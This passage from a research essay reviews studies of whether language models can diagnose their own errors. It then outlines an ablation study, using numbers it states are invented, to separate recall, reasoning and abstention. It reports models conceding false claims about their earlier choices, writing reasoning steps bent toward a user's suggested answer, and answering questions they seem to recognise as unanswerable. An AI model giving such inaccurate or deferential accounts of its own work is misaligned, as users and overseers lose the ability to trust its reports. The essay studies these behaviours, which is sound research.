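The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifiers could learn from as many as 450 examples. But it shows the names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy. The likely reason is that models recall facts about frequently mentioned subjects better and respond differently when a prompt contradicts those facts. A model that says "I relied on memory" when answering a question about France could therefore be guessing from how famous France is.

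### Models that explain their own mistakes

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six frontier models misjudged an author's age, were given the correct age and then explained the error. The explanations attributed the error to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 used "stereotype" or a related word. DeepSeek V4 described the bias most fluently but was also the model most affected by it.

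DeepSeek's diagnosis might still have been correct, since a system can recognise a bias and still be unable to avoid it. But the quality of a model's explanations did not correspond to the quality of its judgements, so a good explanation did not make the judgement more trustworthy. Each session started afresh, so there was no way to find out whether explaining the bias would reduce it.

People often defend a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested fifteen models for the same tendency. Each model compared two chatbot replies, chose one and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time.

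The models could detect the false claim just by reading the conversation, which still contained their original choice and reasons. When Wu had the models state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Wu presents this as evidence that models match text instead of monitoring themselves, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Even those four could still read their original choice, so accepting the claim may reflect deference or inattention.

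Deference is common. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to abandon it, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4 percent. A user who asks "did you misremember that?" might therefore get a "yes" whatever caused the error.

Models tend to stick with an earlier answer when it is their own, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that this tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. An experimenter could test whether attribution also affects diagnosis by asking a model what kind of error an answer contains, with and without telling it that the answer was its own.

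The reasoning a model writes before its answer is sometimes a better record of its computation than an explanation given afterwards. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched the computation that the Anthropic researchers traced. But when a user suggested an answer to a cosine problem that the model could not work out, it chose its steps to reach that answer.

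A reader who finds a logical error in a model's reasoning also cannot assume that it affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. The models corrected the error in 27 percent of cases. In others, they carried it through to a wrong answer, or ignored it without comment and still answered correctly.

### Self-report as a third task

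Ablation can test self-report as a third task, alongside recall and inference. The questions must allow either recall or inference to fail, because if a model gets a birthday wrong, anyone can tell from the question that the error came from memory, without introspection. One suitable question is "Was Marie Curie older than Lise Meitner?", answered with only yes or no, because a wrong answer could come from a false date or a faulty comparison.

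Suppose an experimenter disturbs a component used for recall or for comparison while the model answers, restores it, and then asks what went wrong. The restored model's attention heads can still read the activations from the disturbed run, so access is possible. The experimenter then repeats the test with another component ablated during the report. These invented results show one possible outcome:

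| Disturbed while answering | Ablated during the report | Wrong answers | Errors blamed on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Nothing | 40% | 80% |
| Comparison | Nothing | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | Reporting component | 40% | 50% |
| Comparison | Reporting component | 40% | 50% |

With nothing ablated during the report, G = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so changing the cause of the error changes the report. Ablating the reporting component reduces G to 0. To show that this ablation damages only the report, the experimenter would also have to ablate the component while the model answers and find its answers unchanged. If ablating some component raised G instead, that component had probably been suppressing or distorting available information, causing the model to misreport.

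Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closest to such a study, though they examine choices instead of errors. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character values an option x at

U(x) = Σ p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where x_i is one of five attributes, such as price or noise, min_i and max_i are its lowest and highest possible values, and p_i is its random weight. The researchers estimated the weights behind the model's choices, and asked the model to report its weights in a separate conversation.

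The model learned to make the choices before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights.

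Atkinson and colleagues then removed what the model had learned, one layer after another. This damaged both choices and reports, and the layers that mattered were five or six positions earlier in the version that reported accurately. Perhaps the model can describe a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. Another result supports this explanation: in a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced more accurate reports than training later layers as well.

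The researchers also measured how similar the components important for choosing were to those important for reporting. They used 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately and one that did not. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This supports the idea that accurate reports draw on the same components as the choices they describe.

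However, similarity varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so a low score is little reason to distrust a particular model. The researchers also built all the accurate reporters on the version with more training and all the inaccurate ones on the version with less, so other effects of the extra training could have contributed to the difference.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, disrupted reports more selectively. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked three open models where it was. In each model, they found 32 "gate" heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that influence which position it names. Resetting the gate heads to the outputs they produce without an injection made the models answer "none" more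 often, even when the router heads carried the location. This counts as misreporting, though artificially induced, because the location had reached a late layer.

But Zou and colleagues do not report whether resetting these heads affects other tasks, so they have not shown that reporting can fail while other abilities stay intact. They also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best, which makes the models look more capable of introspection than they would with arbitrary concepts.

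Much simpler artificial agents show a cleaner dissociation. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes agents with a "self-model" that helps them rate their confidence. Removing it left their accuracy at about 88 percent but made their confidence ratings no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). However, the designers built the self-model as a separate part for this purpose, and a language model may have no such part. Rating confidence also doesn't require an agent to identify why an answer is wrong.

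Training might teach a model to diagnose its errors. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to identify injected concepts, including some that were not in its training. But ordinary training can teach a model to rely on something correlated with an internal signal instead of the signal itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this in many of the hundreds of models it trained to report signals such as the activation of a single neuron. Changing the signal and training the models to report the new value made their reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

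If researchers could disturb recall and comparison separately, they might be able to use the same method to train a model to report which had failed. They would then have to check that the model could also diagnose errors that occur without intervention, and had not merely learned to recognise their interventions. If false dates and faulty comparisons turned out to come from the same component, "I misremembered" and "I reasoned badly" might not describe different causes.

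## A study that could separate the rival hypotheses

None of the experiments described so far counts false facts, invalid conclusions and abstentions in the same ablated models. The study outlined here would count all three, but nobody has run it. Many of its steps come from published work. Its numbers are invented except where a source is named.

### Four hypotheses and what they predict

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 factual questions and 1,000 logic problems and gets 60 percent of each set right. It lacks an answer to the other 40 percent. It abstains on half of these and answers the rest wrongly, so each set produces 20 percent wrong answers and 20 percent abstentions. (These figures ignore lucky guesses.)

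The experimenter then tries three ablations:

- The *recall ablation* disables components that matter for factual questions. Any task that relies on them loses a third of its right answers, so accuracy falls from 60 to 40 percent. The model still abstains on half of what it lacks, so wrong answers rise from 20 to 30 percent.
- The *inference ablation* does the same with components that matter for logic problems.
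- The *answer-or-abstain ablation* weakens the tendency to abstain, so the model answers 90 percent of what it lacks instead of 50 percent. Wrong answers rise to 36 percent (0.9 × 40) and abstentions fall to 4 percent. The experimenter finds this ablation using factual questions alone, to see whether it also affects logic.

The fourth measure, fluency, is the percentage of well-formed answers when the model rewrites sentences in the past tense. This task requires neither stored facts nor logic, so a lower score would indicate general damage. All four hypotheses predict no change.

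If facts and logic depend on *separate components*, each with its own control over abstaining, every ablation should affect only one kind of error:

| Ablation | False facts | Invalid conclusions | Abstentions (facts / logic) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 / 20 | 99 |
| Recall | 30 | 20 | 30 / 20 | 99 |
| Inference | 20 | 30 | 20 / 30 | 99 |
| Answer-or-abstain | 36 | 20 | 4 / 20 | 99 |

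If *one common component* helps to recall facts, draw conclusions and decide whether to answer, all three searches should find it. The three ablations are then really the same ablation. Suppose that it costs the model a third of its right answers and also makes it answer 75 percent of what it lacks:

| Ablation | False facts | Invalid conclusions | Abstentions (facts / logic) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
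| None | 20 | 20 | 20 / 20 | 99 |
| Recall | 45 | 45 | 15 / 15 | 99 |
| Inference | 45 | 45 | 15 / 15 | 99 |
| Answer-or-abstain | 45 | 45 | 15 / 15 | 99 |

The third hypothesis combines separate contents with a *shared decision* to answer or abstain:

| Ablation | False facts | Invalid conclusions | Abstentions (facts / logic) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 / 20 | 99 |
| Recall | 30 | 20 | 30 / 20 | 99 |
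| Inference | 20 | 30 | 20 / 30 | 99 |
| Answer-or-abstain | 36 | 36 | 4 / 4 | 99 |

Two findings make this hypothesis worth testing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway, so noticing a problem and abstaining seem to be different steps. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) report that abstentions made for different reasons partly share a direction in activation space, though they did not test logic. When they subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests from a small Qwen model's activations, the model said that an invented actress had played a film character it had previously failed to recognise.

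The last hypothesis is a *series*, in which reasoning depends on recall but recall does not depend on reasoning:

| Ablation | False facts | Invalid conclusions | Abstentions (facts / logic) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 / 20 | 99 |
| Recall | 30 | 30 | 30 / 30 | 99 |
| Inference | 20 | 30 | 20 / 30 | 99 |
| Answer-or-abstain | 36 | 20 | 4 / 20 | 99 |

The series hypothesis makes no prediction about abstaining, so the last row assumes separate controls. Reasoning depends on recall when its premises must come from memory. For example, nobody can work out whether Curie was older than Meitner without knowing their birth dates. The logic problems in this study therefore state every premise. Reasoning could still share mechanisms with recall if a model fetches a premise from the prompt with the same components it uses to fetch a fact from memory.

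This resembles the serial theory of human memory that KF's case undermined. A model that recalled facts badly but reasoned normally would be equivalent to KF. The OLMo model that Merullo and colleagues edited comes close, because it lost many facts but did as well as before on Boolean logic.

### Choosing the questions

The factual questions need to include facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. To sort them, the experimenter can ask each question ten times, as Cavus and colleagues did, but record refusals separately. A question counts as known if the model gets it right all ten times, and as unknown if it never does. The test set has 600 known and 400 unknown questions. The experimenter should ask them all again before the ablations, because the model will have got some right ten times by luck, and its accuracy on those would seem to fall even if the ablations had no effect.

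The unknown questions should be about real but obscure things. An invented name may look odd, and a model that can recognise odd names may still be unable to recognise when it lacks information about real people.

The logic problems use invented words, as in "Every blick is a torp. No torp is a vane. Mip is a blick. Is Mip a vane?" *JustLogic* (2025) combines seven forms of argument into proofs of adjustable size to generate deduction problems whose answers don't depend on world knowledge. It also includes problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", unlike RuleTaker and PrOntoQA-OOD, which *QMFOL* (2026) lists as having only true and false statements.

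The model chooses between "yes", "no", "the premises don't settle it" and "I can't work it out". Only the last counts as an abstention. The experimenter can match the factual questions by lengthening the proofs until the model reliably solves only 600 of the 1,000 problems. Another benchmark in the *QMFOL* comparison, ProverQA, has proofs of up to nine steps, though the experimenter may need longer ones for the strongest models.

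Guessing complicates the match because a model that guesses among the three substantive answers will be right a third of the time and will get all ten attempts wrong less than 2 percent of the time. If a problem counted as unsolved only when the model never got it right, the rule would select problems that mislead the model and exclude nearly all of those on which it guesses. Allowing up to five right answers in ten would include about 92 percent of the problems on which it guesses.

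Invented words also have a drawback, because they remove the influence of a believable conclusion. A component that favours plausible continuations might produce both invented birthdays and the error about migrating sparrows, yet have no effect on problems about blicks and torps. The study therefore needs a second set of logic problems with the same structure but familiar nouns, like the syllogisms about chefs, doctors and writers that Han and colleagues used, and half of them should have believable conclusions. If an ablation changes the invented birthdays and the errors on these problems, but not the errors on problems with invented words, the shared mechanism is probably a preference for plausible answers.

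### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

A single score can't show whether a model has lost answers or become more willing to guess. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models. The first answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right. The second answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05 percent incorrectly and 4.95 percent correctly, while the second answers 8 percent incorrectly and 72 percent correctly. Neither the rate of false answers nor the overall accuracy shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also get 99 percent right if it gave only its most confident answers.

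They therefore report two numbers:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

In the constructed study, the intact model has 80 percent coverage and 25 percent risk on factual questions. The recall ablation lowers coverage to 70 percent and raises risk to 43 percent. The answer-or-abstain ablation raises coverage to 96 percent and risk to 37.5 percent. Both ablations increase risk, but they move coverage in opposite directions.

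Comparing the response to each question before and after the ablation also helps. If a known question goes from right to wrong, the model has probably lost a fact, while if an unknown one goes from abstained to wrong, its decision about whether to answer has probably changed. Zhang and colleagues used a similar count to compare TruthRL, a training method that rewards abstention, with withholding the original model's least confident answers. With the best measure of confidence they tried at that stage, about 84 to 85 percent of the questions declined under each method were ones the original model would have got wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which an overall error rate would not have shown.

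*AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its judge, a language model, to count both "I don't know" and responses that point out problems with the question as abstentions. A judge following those instructions might count "the premises don't settle it" as an abstention even when it is the right answer, so the fixed options are safer for logic questions. For factual questions, a second judge has to check whether the answers are correct. Itai and colleagues used only a judge that identifies abstentions, so they measured how often the model abstained but not how often its answers were false.

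### Finding the components

The experimenter needs 2,000 items of each kind, 1,000 for choosing the components and 1,000 for testing them. Problems built from the same template should stay in the same half, or the test set will contain near-copies of problems used to choose the components.

For recall and inference, the experimenter can rank neurons using pairs of nearly identical questions, as Han and colleagues did, and confirm the top ones by patching. For abstention, the experimenter can follow Itai and colleagues, who used 64 pairs of questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. They subtracted the average for one kind of question from the average for the other, as Lim and colleagues did, and tested the resulting direction on 128 other pairs. Directions from unmatched questions had consistently smaller effects, presumably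 because they also captured irrelevant differences in wording.

Before ablating anything, the experimenter should compare the lists of neurons. If two lists contain L₁ and L₂ of a model's N neurons, the number they would share by chance is

L₁ × L₂ / N

which is how *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* calculates it for attention heads. Two lists of 400 neurons from a model with 400,000 should share 0.4 by chance. If they share 200, a common component becomes more plausible, though the ablations still have to show that the shared neurons matter for both tasks.

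### Doses, methods and controls

The study should run each ablation at several strengths, because a single strength can make damage look more or less selective than it is. In one of Han and colleagues' models, the smallest ablation reduced accuracy about 13 times as much on tasks in the same domain as on tasks in other domains, but for the largest ablation the ratio was less than 3.

Itai and colleagues both added and subtracted the abstention direction, at five strengths. They mainly report the second strongest, which changed abstention most while seldom making the output collapse into repetition. Adding the direction tests whether an intervention can remove errors. If adding it made the model in the example answer only 10 percent of the questions about facts it lacks, false facts would fall to 4 percent. If the decision is shared, invalid conclusions would also fall to 4 percent.

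The study also needs at least two kinds of ablation. The main one should replace activations with their average, which avoids inserting a particular wrong answer. Swapping in activations from a matched question is a poor choice as the main method, because an activation from the question about Meitner could supply Meitner's date and directly create a false fact about Curie. The swap is still useful as a check, as is holding later components fixed to prevent self-repair.

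For comparison, the experimenter ablates many random sets of neurons, each with the same number in every layer as the chosen set. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model, a randomly ablated one and one with chosen parts removed. It also spreads the chosen parts proportionally over the layers, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. This could miss a mechanism confined to one layer, so it works better as an extra condition than as the main ablation. The control for the abstention direction should be random directions of the same length, which had no effect in Itai and colleagues' experiments.

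The experimenter should repeat the study in several models from different families and analyse each model separately. Davies describes Alfonso Caramazza's similar argument that averaging patients' results is meaningless unless their damage is identical in every relevant respect. If recall and reasoning shared a component in half the models and used separate ones in the other half, the average would describe none of them. After each wrong answer, the experimenter could also restore the model and ask it whether it had misremembered or reasoned badly.

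### Testing whether the ablations differ

The main statistical test is for an *interaction*, meaning that the difference between the effects of the recall and inference ablations depends on the task. Percentages near 0 or 100 can make this test misleading, as an example with unmatched tasks shows.

Suppose a model gets 98 percent of easy factual questions and 60 percent of logic problems right, and an ablation divides the odds of a right answer by three on both. The odds on facts fall from 49:1 to about 16:1, which is 94 percent accuracy. The odds on logic fall from 1.5:1 to 0.5:1, which is 33 percent. Recall loses 4 points and logic loses 27, so the ablation seems to spare recall even though it changed the odds by the same factor. A score already at its maximum cannot rise at all. Itai and colleagues' model already refused every harmful request, so adding the refusal direction could not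 raise that rate.

The usual remedy is to analyse the log-odds:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Dividing the odds by three always lowers L by 1.1, whatever the starting point. The interaction is then

I = [L(F_R) − L(F_I)] − [L(C_R) − L(C_I)]

where F is the rate of false facts, C is the rate of invalid conclusions, and the subscripts R and I stand for the recall and inference ablations. The tables above predict I = 1.08 for separate components and for a shared decision, 0.54 for a series and 0 for a common component.

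However, log-odds are not always the right scale. An ablation might make a model fail on one in five of the items it used to get right, whatever the task. Accuracy would then fall from 98 to 78 percent on facts and from 60 to 48 percent on logic. The odds of a correct answer would fall by a factor of 13.5 on facts but only 1.6 on logic, so log-odds would show an interaction even though the ablation caused the same proportional loss of accuracy on both tasks.

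Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 kilometres an hour faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40, but only about 14 if it was 60, so equal changes in speed are unequal changes in time. Some interactions disappear when the researcher changes the scale, and Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn about this particularly for yes-or-no outcomes and for scores with a floor or ceiling. Only a crossover survives every rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. The strongest claims should therefore rest on a crossover, with the log-odds test measuring its size. Matching the tasks at 60 percent accuracy also helps, because equal falls from the same starting point remain equal on any scale the tasks share.

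### How precise would 1,000 items be?

Suppose that the recall ablation makes 130 factual answers newly wrong, while 30 that were wrong before are now right or abstentions. False facts rise by 100 in 1,000, or 10 points. For the same questions asked twice, the standard error is

√(130 + 30 − 100²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 7.6 to 12.4 points. With the 30 questions of each kind that Fartale and colleagues used, the standard error for the same pattern would be about 7 points.

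For the interaction, the standard error is roughly

√Σ 1/(n · p · (1 − p))

where the sum covers the four error rates and n is 1,000. With rates of 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent it is 0.15, so an interaction of 1.08 would have an interval of about 0.79 to 1.37. That excludes both the 0 of a common component and the 0.54 of a series.

These intervals assume that the items are independent, which problems from one template are not. If the 1,000 problems came from 50 templates with 20 versions each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only about 345 independent problems:

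1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345

The intervals would be 1.7 times as wide, so the series would be harder to exclude. The experimenter should use many templates and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole templates.

### Reading the outcomes

How far a result shifts support depends on how probable each hypothesis makes it. The following probabilities are rough guesses, and each column adds up to 1:

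| Outcome | Separate | Common | Shared decision | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ablation raises one kind of error | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Same, but answer-or-abstain raises both | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Every ablation raises both | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Recall raises both, inference only invalid conclusions | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| No selective effect, or general damage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

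Suppose all four hypotheses start at 25 percent. If each ablation raises only one kind of error, the probability of separate components rises to 59 percent, while a common component and a shared decision fall to 18 percent each. A common component remains possible because a thorough search may find a small part specific to each task even when the tasks share everything else. Reporting every ablation, not just the most selective ones, would weaken this objection to separate components. A shared decision remains possible because the search for it used only factual questions and may have found a control that applies only to facts. A second search, using logic problems with a missing premise, could check this.

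If the answer-or-abstain ablation raises both kinds of error, the probability of the shared-decision hypothesis rises to 67 percent. The ablation might still have damaged recall and inference instead of the decision. That damage would make the model get fewer known questions and solvable problems right, whereas changing only the decision would leave accuracy at 60 percent. Invalid conclusions could also increase less than the table predicts, because a model with no signal that its reasoning has failed would not abstain even without the ablation.

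If every ablation raises both kinds of error, the probability of a common component rises to 57 percent. This result is an association, so the objection about neighbouring components applies, and the experimenter should divide the ablated set into smaller groups. Normal fluency doesn't rule out general damage, since a model might write well and still misread questions. Asking it questions that are answered in an accompanying passage would detect that problem. If the three lists of neurons hardly overlap, they probably don't form one component, even though the effects of ablating them look alike.

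If the recall ablation raises both errors and the inference ablation raises only invalid conclusions, the series reaches 69 percent. But a single resource could also explain this, if logic needs more of it than recall does and the inference ablation simply does less damage. A stronger inference ablation can separate the two explanations:

| Ablation | False facts | Invalid conclusions |
|---|---|---|
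| Recall | 30 | 30 |
| Inference | 20 | 30 |
| Inference, stronger | 20 | 40 |

The first and last rows form a crossover, which a single resource can't produce. A series can also produce one, so a crossover does not by itself favour separate components over a series. The two can be distinguished by checking whether the recall ablation makes invalid conclusions more common than in the intact model. If it does, a series fits better than separate components, but two components that overlap without working in a fixed order would fit as well as a series.

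A null result, in which the chosen ablations do no more than random ones, would leave each of the four hypotheses at 25 percent. The relevant components may be too widely spread for the search to find, or backup components may have taken over their role, and either could happen under any of the hypotheses. General damage would be no more informative, so if fluency fell from 99 to 80 percent, the experimenter would have to repeat the ablation at a lower dose.

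A null result on only one task is much more useful. Suppose the recall ablation raises false facts by 10 points and changes invalid conclusions by no more than about 2 points. The rise in false facts shows that the ablation worked, and the logic test was precise enough to detect the increases that the series hypothesis (10 points) and the common-component hypothesis (25 points) predict. This result would count heavily against both hypotheses, provided that holding the later components fixed doesn't reveal a hidden loss in logic.
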